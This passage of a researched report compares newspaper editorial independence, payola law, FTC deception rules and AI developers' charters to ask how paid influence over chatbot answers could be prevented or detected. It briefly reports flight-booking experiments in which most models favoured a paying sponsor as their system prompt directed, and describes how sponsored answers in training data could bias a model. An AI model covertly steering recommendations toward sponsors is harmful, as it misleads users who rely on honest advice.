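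OC Weekly was unimpressed, because the Los Angeles Times had chosen one of its own employees to investigate and had kept the contract's exact terms confidential. Downing and Parks also admitted to "a handful of situations" that were inconsistent with journalistic independence, but did not identify them. In January 2000 the Times gave an editor the new job of overseeing guidelines for cooperation between the newsroom and the business side.

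Downing and Parks both lost their posts that spring, after the Tribune Company acquired the paper's parent. AJR's *Heading for L.A* (2000) describes the Staples deal as particularly damaging to them. But new owners often install their own managers, so the scandal may not have been the only reason.

### Fund advertisements and fund recommendations

Scandals reveal only the breaches that somebody exposes. To look for a more general pattern, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, compared mutual-fund advertising with fund coverage in three personal-finance magazines and two national newspapers from 1997 to 2002. They estimated an equation of this form for each publication:

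Mention = α + γ × A + β × Z + δ + ε

Mention is 1 if the publication wrote favourably about a fund that month and 0 otherwise. A is what the fund's parent company spent on ads in that publication over the previous year. Z covers other reasons to mention the fund, such as past returns, fees, size, ratings and the company's total advertising elsewhere. The δ term limits the comparison to funds of the same type in the same month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If γ is above zero, advertisers' funds get more favourable mentions than otherwise similar funds.

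The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of how many recommendations would have gone to other funds if advertising had played no part.

| Publication | Share of ad revenue from mutual funds | Advertising linked to mentions | Recommendations that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | Yes | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Yes | 22% |
| Money | 15% | Yes | 8.5% |
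| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No | – |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No | – |

The results barely changed when Reuter and Zitzewitz added the funds' later returns to the equation to account for the possibility that good funds advertise more. Advertisers' funds also did not get more negative mentions, which they should have if a magazine's readers were especially interested in the companies that advertise there. Companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before its annual list of 100 recommended funds were more likely to appear on it than companies that did not.

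The researchers acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out other explanations, because companies choose where to advertise. Consumer Reports accepted no advertising, yet the funds it recommended also came from companies that advertised more than average, so a simple correlation between advertising and recommendations is not enough to show influence. The newspapers are an imperfect comparison too, since the Wall Street Journal column mostly reported news about funds and rarely recommended any.

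The bias did little measurable harm to readers, because the funds that advertising appears to have helped onto the lists later performed about as well as those they displaced. Many funds were similar, so a magazine could favour an advertiser without recommending a bad one. A chatbot choosing among many similar mattresses could do the same, and a developer that measured only the quality of the recommendations might not detect the bias. The advertisers still benefited, because a favourable mention in one of the magazines was followed by additional investment worth 7% to 8% of the fund's assets over the next year.

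Reuter and Zitzewitz also describe an earlier study by Reuter of Wine Spectator, a magazine that says it rates wines in blind tastings. It scored advertisers' wines slightly higher than their ratings in Wine Advocate, which takes no ads, would predict. About half of the difference was associated with selective retasting of advertisers' wines. Selective repetition can therefore bias the results of a fair test. An AI developer might likewise test its product rankings without brand names, but repeat the test only when a large advertiser does badly.

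### Car recalls

Fund companies and readers may both want articles about the same funds, which makes their influence hard to separate. Car recalls avoid this problem because owners want to read about dangerous defects, while manufacturers want less coverage. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante and colleagues found that American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

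In a 2017 working paper, Beattie, Durante and colleagues searched 115 daily newspapers from 2000 to 2014 and found about 13,600 articles on recalls by nine car manufacturers. Manufacturers advertise where many people drive their cars, and those people want to know about recalls, so newspapers carrying more of a manufacturer's ads also wrote more often about its recalls. To separate this effect from advertisers' influence, the researchers examined how each newspaper's coverage of each manufacturer changed as that manufacturer's spending there rose or fell. Doubling the spending lowered the chance of any recall article in a given month by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 7%.

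Someone testing a chatbot could make the same initial mistake. If advertisers already differ from non-advertisers, simply comparing the two groups can hide a bias or even reverse its apparent direction. The car study also found that spending from six months to two years earlier mattered, while spending in the last six months did not. A tester who compared answers from shortly before and after a company bought its first ad could therefore miss favouritism that develops over a long relationship.

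Manufacturers do not set their advertising budgets at random, so an unmeasured cause could still explain the link between advertising and coverage. For example, bad publicity might lead a manufacturer to cut its advertising, so low spending would coincide with high coverage. However, Beattie and colleagues found no evidence that manufacturers adjusted their spending in response to recall coverage. They also examined 54 recalls that each affected more than a million vehicles, and again found less coverage where the manufacturer had recently advertised more than usual.

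The effect was stronger for serious defects and weaker in cities with more than two newspapers. It grew after Craigslist, a website with free classified ads, arrived in a paper's area. The increase occurred at papers that employed a classified-ads manager, which probably had the most revenue to lose. Financial pressure can thus weaken separation even if the rules stay the same, while competition for readers helps protect it.

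In the study, the larger papers if anything responded more to car manufacturers' overall spending, while small papers were especially responsive to local dealers, whom their staff were more likely to know personally. This gives little support to editors of large papers, who often regard giving in to advertisers as a failing of small-town papers.

The two studies suggest that editorial separation works better against minor advertisers than major ones. The two national newspapers showed no bias towards fund companies, which supplied less than 4% of their advertising revenue. Car manufacturers were among newspapers' largest advertisers, and the newspapers covered their recalls less. The studies measured different things at mostly different newspapers, so the comparison is loose. Even so, a developer could publish the share of its revenue that comes from its ten largest advertisers, which would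 help outsiders judge the pressure on its staff.

Neither study shows how the bias arose. An advertising manager may have asked for favours, or editors may have avoided trouble without being asked. A rule against giving orders to reporters would prevent only the first.

### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests and rates products, goes beyond editorial separation and refuses outside advertising. It also buys the products it tests at retail prices, Nonprofit Quarterly reports. In the fiscal year ending in May 2017, it spent $2.1 million on cars and $1.5 million on other test products, according to CJR, a journalism magazine. Together, these purchases made up about 1.5% of its $247 million in total expenses. Most of the cost of independent testing came from running an organisation with more than 550 staff and 50 laboratories.

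Testers who buy a mattress in a shop owe the manufacturer nothing, and the manufacturer can't pick out an unusually good one for them because it doesn't know which customers are testers. For the same reason, anyone testing a chatbot needs accounts that look like ordinary ones.

Consumer Reports long restricted companies' use of its ratings in their marketing, but now allows at least some such use. Mouse Print's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non Commercialization Policy* (2024) describes a television commercial in which Kia announced that Consumer Reports recommended four Kia models. Faint small print added that Consumer Reports does not endorse products or services. A rating can remain honest when a manufacturer quotes it, but a rater that charges for permission to quote has a reason to give favourable ratings, because it earns more from them than from unfavourable ones.

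Consumer Reports also earns affiliate commissions, which are payments from shops for customers who arrive through its links. Mouse Print criticised it for disclosing this in tiny print at the end of an article that linked to products which had done well in its tests. Such links usually come with a notice that all the fees support Consumer Reports' nonprofit mission, but the notice does not explain how the organisation keeps the fees from affecting its choice of products. A better safeguard is that its laboratory rates products before the shopping links appear, although the commissions could still influence which well-rated products get an article.

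Complete independence would not guarantee good advice. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that the American share funds Consumer Reports recommended slightly underperformed similar funds, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for risk. Likewise, an AI developer's ad-free pledge is some evidence about its motives but little evidence about its model's accuracy.

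### Separation inside an AI company

At an AI developer, the equivalent of the newsroom is everyone who can change an answer, including the people who choose training data, write system prompts, rank search results and approve new versions of the model. Advertising staff would have no say in these decisions and would report to a different executive. The chief executive would still oversee both groups, so the head of the answer team would need the power to veto a deal and appeal to the board. To avoid Parks's mistake, the head of that team would also have to read every contract that mentions the model or its answers.

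Separate teams can still work towards the same target, and answers can drift towards what advertisers want if staff keep whichever changes raise revenue. The developer should therefore keep advertising revenue, and close substitutes such as ad clicks, out of its measures of answer quality.

The training data needs similar protection. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, warn that developers often train models on users' reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained sponsored material, the model may learn to favour the sponsor even after the campaign ends. Deleting only the sponsored text may leave users' replies referring to things that no longer appear in the conversation. A cautious developer could leave such conversations out of training.

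Software can enforce some rules that newspapers leave to custom. The developer can deny advertising staff access to system prompts and ranking code, and record who made each change, who approved it and why. The people making changes must not be able to erase the record. The Los Angeles Times meeting of 4 March had no printed agenda or minutes, and nine months later the participants still disagreed about whether anyone had mentioned the shared profits. A log would show what someone changed after a spoken request, but not the request itself.

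Employees are the other main source of discovery. If n people know about a secret deal and each has an independent chance s of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

p = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 5%, the chance is 14% if three people know and 64% if twenty do. Requiring several people to approve each change to a prompt or ranking system therefore makes a secret deal harder to hide, and protecting whistleblowers from dismissal or lawsuits raises s. But the formula is optimistic, because people are less likely to object when nobody else does. At the Los Angeles Times, several editors knew, and each saw that the others weren't objecting. A developer could also require employees to report such deals, and route the reports to the board instead of the advertising chief.

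The developer would also publish each breach, naming the payer, the answers affected, the dates and the correction. The Los Angeles Times admitted to a "handful" but did not name them, so readers had nothing to check. An empty list, however, could mean either that there had been no breaches or that nobody had found them.

These measures make steering harder for a salesperson or a middle manager to arrange. They do much less to stop a chief executive who can rewrite the rules, and users cannot confirm that the developer follows the rules unless it lets outside auditors examine the logs and contracts.

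### Answering before fetching the ad

Software can also control the order in which a system answers and advertises. Wu and Bao's proposal does this in part. When the user asks a question, the system searches for ordinary information and an ad at the same time, rather than finishing an unsponsored answer before fetching the ad. The model may then reason privately about the unsponsored material alone, although this step is optional. The system then adds the ad to the model's input between special tags, and the model writes a single answer that draws on both the ad and the ordinary information.

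Wu and Bao want the system to trace each part of the answer to its source, so that it can disclose sponsored material. They also set a limit on the loss of quality:

U(answer with ads) ≥ α × U(answer without ads)

U is a measure of usefulness, and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If α is 0.9, ads may make the answer up to 10% less useful. Even an α of 1 would not guarantee answer independence, because an ad could still determine which of two equally good mattresses the answer names. The design is for managing sponsored answers, whereas OpenAI promises that ads do not influence its answers at all.

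In a stricter design, the model would finish its answer and the developer would save a time-stamped copy before the ad system chose an ad to show beneath it. The ad could not have influenced that answer, and an auditor could use the saved copy to check that the user received the same text. This design would not remove a bias already present in the model's weights or the search ranking. The developer would also have to keep the ad out of the model's input when the user asks a follow-up question, or the ad could influence the next answer.

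Wu and Bao also consider how users might recover an unsponsored answer. One method is to have a separate, ad-free model remove the promotional material, but they note that this may fail because a paid recommendation can look just like genuine advice. The other is to ask the same question from several accounts with different profiles and keep only what the answers have in common. This removes a sponsored mattress that was recommended to only one account, but keeps one whose manufacturer has paid to appear in every answer.

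### What a model lacks

Newspapers' rules depend on people willing to defend them. Journalists tend to be more loyal to their profession's principles than to their employer's profits. They publish under their own names and can take their reputations to another paper. In the Staples affair, for example, competitors broke the story and hundreds of the paper's own journalists publicly confronted their publisher.

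Unlike a journalist, a model has no byline to protect and cannot move to a rival employer or publicly report pressure to favour a sponsor. In the flight-booking experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues, most models favoured the sponsor because the system prompt told them to. Claude 4.5 Opus resisted when the sponsors were payday lenders, but a developer can replace the instruction or retrain the model.

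The engineers and researchers who build the model are therefore the closest equivalent to journalists. They are identifiable, and they can find work at competing companies. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI and published her objections to its advertising plans. But AI developers have no tradition comparable to the wall between editorial and advertising, and steering a model may require only a few people, whereas a newspaper that wanted to favour an advertiser throughout its coverage would have to involve many reporters and editors, any of whom might talk.

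A model has two advantages over a journalist. Reporters see the ads in their paper and know which companies help to pay their salaries, and that alone may make them cautious. A developer can keep its list of advertisers out of the model's training data and prompts, although the model may still learn from public sources that a company advertises heavily. The developer can also test for a suspected influence by removing it and asking the model the same question again, which isn't possible with a reporter who already knows about an advertiser.

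## Disclosure law: radio payola and the rule against deception

The Staples Center deal broke the Los Angeles Times' own principles, and the paper suffered mainly embarrassment. But an American radio station breaks federal law if it takes money to play a record without telling its listeners. This practice, called payola, closely resembles paid steering, because listeners can't tell which songs a record company paid for.

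The payola statutes cover broadcasters, not chatbots. But a more general American law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, and it applies to a developer that publicly promises independent answers.

### The scandal of 1959–60

In late 1959 a US House subcommittee that had investigated rigged television quiz shows began to investigate disc jockeys. At its hearings the next year, disc jockeys described taking money from record companies. Alan Freed, who had done much to popularise rock and roll, lost his jobs in New York and later pleaded guilty to commercial bribery under state law. The court fined him $300. Dick Clark, the host of the television show American Bandstand, gave up his interests in music companies and kept his programme.

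The Communications Act of 1934 already required stations to announce when they had been paid to broadcast something. But record companies often paid disc jockeys personally, so the station might not have received any money or known about the payment. In 1960 Congress extended the duty to disclose to anyone who made or accepted such a payment.

These duties are now in sections 317 and 508 of title 47 of the US Code. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, describes a chain of disclosure that ends with the audience.

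| Who has the duty | Whom they must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever pays, such as a record company | The station | Before the broadcast |
| The employee who accepts the payment | The station | Before the broadcast |
| The station | Its audience, naming whoever paid | During the broadcast |

The station must also make reasonable efforts to learn of payments from its staff and suppliers, so it can't protect itself by never asking. Anyone who breaks section 508 risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both for each violation, according to FindLaw's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts*. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, so deterrence also depends on the threat of prison or dismissal. If a programme director took a $4,000 bribe and risked only the maximum fine, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 40% before the director could expect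 to lose money.

Payola law binds the payer, the employee and the station, so an investigator can look for evidence in several places and offer leniency to whoever cooperates first. An AI developer's promise binds only the developer, not a mattress maker that secretly pays for recommendations. The mattress maker might bribe an engineer to alter the training data without the developer's knowledge. A payola law for chatbots would make the mattress maker and the engineer liable too.

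Such a law would still be weaker than answer independence in that it would let a developer sell recommendations if it labeled them. Sections 317 and 508 prohibit only undisclosed payments, so a station may sell airplay if it announces the sale.

### Emails from the record companies

Forty-five years after the scandal, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, found that record companies were still paying for airplay. Sony BMG was the first to settle, for $10 million, as Hits Daily Double's *Sony BMG Admits Wrongdoing* reported. Spitzer's office said the company had given holidays and electronics to the people who chose the music, and had given stations prizes for listeners' contests and money for running costs. The company had also bought airplay disguised as advertising and paid stations through middlemen known as independent promoters.

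Spitzer published 59 pages of Sony's emails and memos. RBR's *Sony BMG settlement spells out radio group involvement* (2005) quotes an email in which a promotion executive told a colleague that "it cost us over 4000.00 to get Franz", meaning the band Franz Ferdinand, onto a station in Buffalo. The money paid for four trips to Miami and a hotel. Listeners could not have learned about the trips from the station's playlist.

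Warner Music settled in November 2005. Levine (2005), in *And You Thought Payola Was Dead*, noted that the allegations ranged from cash bribes to trips with Madonna, and that station employees had apparently asked for some of the payments. Universal Music settled for $12 million in May 2006. Spitzer collected a total of $30 million from the four biggest record companies and $6.25 million from the broadcasters CBS Radio and Entercom, according to Inside Music Media's *The Hypocrisy of the Payola Settlement*. CBS Radio also had to set up an internal system to detect future abuses.

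Spitzer criticised the FCC for doing nothing. The FCC then opened its own investigation, prompted by his, and in 2007 four radio companies agreed to pay $12.5 million. Next TV's *FCC Releases Payola Consent Decree* lists the shares as $4 million for Entercom, $3.5 million for Clear Channel, $3 million for CBS Radio and $2 million for Citadel. The consent decree, a settlement with binding terms, did not require the companies to admit guilt.

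The companies also agreed to appoint compliance officers at their largest stations and to keep a database of gifts worth more than $25, according to MediaPost's *Playing For Keeps*. An inspector can compare such a database with the playlists, and an employee who leaves out a gift commits a second offence that may be easier to prove than the payola itself. An AI developer could keep a similar register of everything it receives from companies whose products its model might recommend.

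### Whether payola stopped

Paul Porter, co-founder of the watchdog group Industry Ears, expected playlists to stay much the same. "[A] fine doesn't stop payola," he told Pollstar, and he thought $12 million was nothing to the four companies. Later events suggest he was at least partly right. After Rolling Stone reported that payola was still common, an FCC commissioner asked the record industry's trade group for information, which it said it did not have. The commissioner then wrote to the record companies, according to Broadcast Law Blog.

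The FCC returned to payola in February 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that stations were pressing artists to perform free, for example at a station's festival, in return for more airplay. The FCC warned broadcasters about "covert manipulation of radio airplay", as JD Supra's *FCC Enforcement Advisory Issued Regarding Payola and the Sponsorship Identification Requirements* reports. Artists may still perform free, but a station that gives airplay in exchange must disclose the arrangement every time it plays their songs. Later that month the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, questioned iHeartMedia, a large radio company, about its country music festival.

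Payola therefore continued after both the 1960 law and the settlements, although we can't tell from these cases whether it became rarer. The change in its form is clearer. Record companies could pay stations through middlemen without appearing in the stations' accounts, and free concerts gave stations a discount instead of a payment. A developer could similarly be paid through an advertising agency or with cheaper computing.

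Some of the business also moved to services that the broadcasting law does not cover. Spotify, the music streaming service, offers a programme called Discovery Mode, in which rights holders accept a lower royalty in exchange for Spotify's software being more likely to recommend the songs they choose. Spotify describes the programme publicly, so it is not a secret bribe, but a listener can't tell whether a particular song was recommended because of the lower royalty.

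Wright (2006) opposed the crackdown in a post titled *Why Spitzer's Payola Attacks Will Harm Consumers*. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1979 that payola was a price for scarce airtime, and that small record companies could use it to compete with large ones. An unknown mattress maker might make the same case for paying for an AI model's recommendations. The argument is a reasonable defence of payment, but it does little to justify keeping the payment secret, since the small company could buy an announced play or a labelled ad.

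The FCC has also applied section 317 to sponsored news, which is closer to a chatbot's advice than a song is. According to Broadcast Law Blog's *broadcaster liability for sponsored program*, the FCC proposed fining Sinclair, a television company, $13,376,200 over reports on a cancer institute that viewers would have taken for ordinary journalism. The proposed fine was larger than the total the four radio companies paid.

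### When a promise becomes enforceable

No statute obliges OpenAI to keep advertisers' influence out of ChatGPT's answers. Its own announcement creates the obligation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used the same test since 1983. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
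- It is material, meaning that it matters to their decisions.

The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the test covers implied claims and half-truths, and that misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains that the FTC does not need to find a customer whom the company fooled. The FTC also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

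An omission can be deceptive even without a promise, and the FTC has taken that view of paid search results. In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC about seven search companies, including AltaVista, AOL Time Warner and Microsoft. In June 2002 FTC staff told search engines to disclose paid placement and paid inclusion more clearly, but took no action against the seven (FTC, 2002). ClickZ's *FTC Warns Sites on Paid Listings* reports that the staff also declined to say whether the practices were legal.

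Search engines faced little risk if they ignored that advice. A journalist who had covered them since 1996 later complained in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the FTC did not seem to be enforcing its guidelines. By then Google was also moving its shopping results to paid listings. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* reports that the FTC wrote again in June 2013, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones. Mary Engle, the FTC official who signed the letters, acknowledged a "decline in compliance".

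In her main letter, Engle wrote that consumers expect a search engine to choose and rank its natural results by relevance, so including or ranking a result even partly because of payment is advertising. Manatt's *FTC to Search Engines* quotes the passage. In a shorter letter, Engle (2013) asked specialised search engines either to set advertising clearly apart or to make clear that payment had affected the results. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot recommends a mattress partly because the maker paid, the recommendation is an ad. But the letters are advice from FTC staff about how Section 5 applies, and a court would not have to follow them.

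### What Twitter paid

In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for misleading its users about advertising. From 2013 to 2019 it had asked them for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, and more than 140 million people supplied them. Twitter also let advertisers use this information to target ads.

The FTC could get that money because Twitter had accepted an order in 2011, after earlier security failures, that forbade it to misrepresent how it protected users' private information. For a first deception under Section 5, the FTC generally obtains an order to stop, and large fines come only if the company breaks that order. A developer with no such order against it could therefore sell influence, get caught and owe no federal fine, although many states can impose penalties for a first offence.

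Twitter could afford even the payment for its second offence, which was about 3% of its 2021 revenue. A hypothetical developer that earned $500 million a year from selling influence could pay $150 million every year and still profit, unless the scandal also drove away customers.

Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and said it had been inadvertent. No outside test had uncovered it. Users could not trace their phone numbers through Twitter's own systems.

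### Proving that a developer broke its promise

Suppose a developer promises that ads do not influence its answers, then signs a private contract with a mattress maker to recommend the maker's products more often. The legal case is simple once the FTC has the contract. The promise is an express claim, it is false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. Users choose a chatbot for advice partly because they think the advice is honest, so the presumption would be hard to rebut.

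The trade association's payment for answers praising foam mattresses is harder for the FTC to challenge, because the association has not bought an ad. The FTC would have to argue that users understood the promise to rule out any payment for influence. That is an implied claim. Sayyed (2026), in a comment to the FTC, notes that when the meaning of an implied claim is not evident, the agency needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers read it. A survey could provide that evidence. In OpenAI's case, Altman's broader public promise would also help the FTC, because it covers the association's fee.

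Most of the difficulty comes before the FTC demands documents, because it must first suspect something. Spitzer's investigators had emails that stated the price of getting a song played. A developer's contract with the mattress maker might be just as explicit, and the FTC could demand the mattress maker's records too. But a statistical bias towards a brand in the model's answers would probably justify only an inquiry, because a model can favour a brand that paid nothing.

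If the model's answers gradually drifted towards favoring paying merchants, there would be even less evidence, because there would be no emails about selling influence. The lack of intent would not excuse the developer, because its claim that ads have no influence could still be false. But the FTC would have to show that the ads caused the change in the answers.

The rule that companies must be able to back up their claims may help here, because the FTC could ask what evidence the developer had when it made its promise. A developer that had separated its ad code but never tested whether revenue targets affected the model's answers would have weak evidence. The rule therefore shifts some of the work of checking the promise to the developer, the only party that can run the model with and without the suspected influence.

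### A promise withdrawn in advance

A developer can avoid most of this liability by changing its promise before it sells any influence. If it announces on Monday that sponsors may influence answers and starts selling that influence on Tuesday, Tuesday's answers do not contradict any current promise. Section 5 requires a company to describe its product truthfully, but it does not generally require the company to keep the product the same.

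The developer would still have to tell users clearly that its promise had changed. A quiet edit to a help page might itself be deceptive, because users who remember the old promise could keep relying on it. The FTC has also objected to companies that apply a new privacy policy to data they collected under an old one, but that principle offers little protection here because the model's future answers are not data that users handed over under the old terms.

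Anthropic's revisit clause would make a public reversal of its ad-free pledge hard to attack as deception. Secretly taking an advertiser's money while the pledge stands would be much easier to attack. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise secretly but does little to stop a developer from dropping it openly.

### Current law and proposals for AI answers

The table separates the rules that already bind developers from guidance and proposals.

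| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on paid recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US) | Law | Developers may not deceive users about them |
| FTC letters to search engines (US) | Staff guidance | Search engines should make paid ranking recognisable |
| FTC statement on steering AI outputs (US) | Proposal | Undisclosed steering may count as deception |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Law | Traders must disclose payment for a higher rank in search results |
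| Digital Services Act (EU) | Law, with ChatGPT's extra duties due by January 2027 | Very large search engines must assess risks, undergo audits and publish an archive of ads |

In a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026, the American FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so steering a model towards other aims without saying so may be deceptive. The FTC (2026) presented the proposal mainly as a response to ideological steering and to state laws such as Colorado's on AI discrimination, but its reasoning applies more broadly. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", and increasing a sponsor's sales would seem to be such an objective. On that reading, a developer that had never promised independence could still be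 liable for selling influence over its model's answers without disclosing it.

The proposal would also protect a developer that truthfully stated its model's aims, as long as the statement was prominent and not buried in the terms of service. A developer that plainly told users that sponsors influence its recommendations would probably be protected.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that there is no neutral version of a model for a developer to depart from, because training a useful model always involves choices about what it should say. They also argue that a government agency would violate the constitutional protection of free speech by judging those choices, and that even a final policy statement lacks the force of law.

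Their objection is strong against a general duty of accuracy, but it does little to weaken the case against paid steering. The groups accept that the FTC may police companies' claims about their products, and a promise that ads do not influence answers is such a claim. Unlike ideology, paid steering also has a baseline for comparison, which is the same model's answer without the payment.

The same groups list five recent FTC cases about AI products: a tool for detecting AI-written text, a "robot lawyer", facial recognition, weapons screening and promises of earnings. None involved a payment to influence a chatbot's answers, so the FTC would be applying an old rule to new facts.

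Regulators and legislators have taken up closely related issues. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they run companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement, mainly out of concern about harm to children. Senators have proposed a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, September 2026). State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

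The European Union has a rule closer to the problem. Since a 2019 amendment, its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from answering a consumer's online search with results that hide advertising or payment for a higher rank. The ban seems to apply to a chatbot that searches a product catalogue and lists five mattresses. It is less clear whether it covers a single recommendation that the model generates without a search, though the directive's general rules against misleading consumers would still apply.

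ChatGPT also faces new duties under the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). It has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

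One of those duties is to keep a public archive of ads that names who paid for them. A secret contract for favourable answers would not appear there, but the archive would give outside testers the list of advertisers they need to compare the model's answers about advertisers with its answers about non-advertisers. The Act also provides for independent audits, data access for researchers, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

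The scope of these duties is still unsettled. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe them as applying to ChatGPT's search function, and they expect many questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise it. If the duties stop at search, an auditor might be able to examine a mattress recommendation that ChatGPT based on web pages, but not one it wrote without searching.

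## Public benefit charters: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

A developer can withdraw a promise on its website by editing the page, but removing one from its charter, the founding document it files with the state, requires a vote by its directors and usually its stockholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters require directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit. xAI once had a similar form but gave it up. None of the three companies' stated benefits mentions payment for answers.

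### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Anthropic and OpenAI both have Delaware charters. Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific benefit. This can be almost any good effect on someone other than the stockholders, including artistic, economic, religious or scientific effects. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit, but the statute does not specify how to weight them.

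Delaware law gives directors a lot of room in striking this balance. A decision satisfies their duty if they are informed and disinterested, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who get the balance wrong have not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for lesser failings, so a stockholder who won such a case would more likely get a court order than money.

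A PBC must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards and assesses the company against them. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. A board that measured the company's success by the number of people with free access could truthfully report that ads had helped, because ads pay for free accounts.

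Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's stock market listing made suing much easier. When Anthropic (2026) raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion. At the later offering price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. People who merely use Claude or ChatGPT cannot sue under these provisions, because directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

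No court is known to have held directors of a public benefit corporation liable for striking the wrong balance between profit and public benefit. Directors who let the company take money to tilt a model's answers would have a strong defence if they had studied the proposal, had no personal stake in it and could give a plausible reason for it.

The PBC form is more useful to directors who want to refuse money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk, but Gadinis thinks they would have breached their duties by refusing, because his price was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's directors could have considered the public as well as the price.

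Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of the voting stock to approve a company's conversion into a PBC, and a matching rule covered conversion back. Delaware removed both rules in 2020, so a simple majority of the voting stock can now approve either change unless the charter requires more.

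### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its share filing of October 2026 sets out five classes of stock, which separate financial rights from voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total while Class F exists | Yes |
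| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Anthropic's Class A shares now trade on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83 on 18 November, with trading due to start the next day. The initial sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the time the offering closed on 20 November, the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. Buyers of these shares have little say in how Anthropic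 runs its business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites Anthropic's warning in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote.

Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. By contrast, each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, though all have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

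The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

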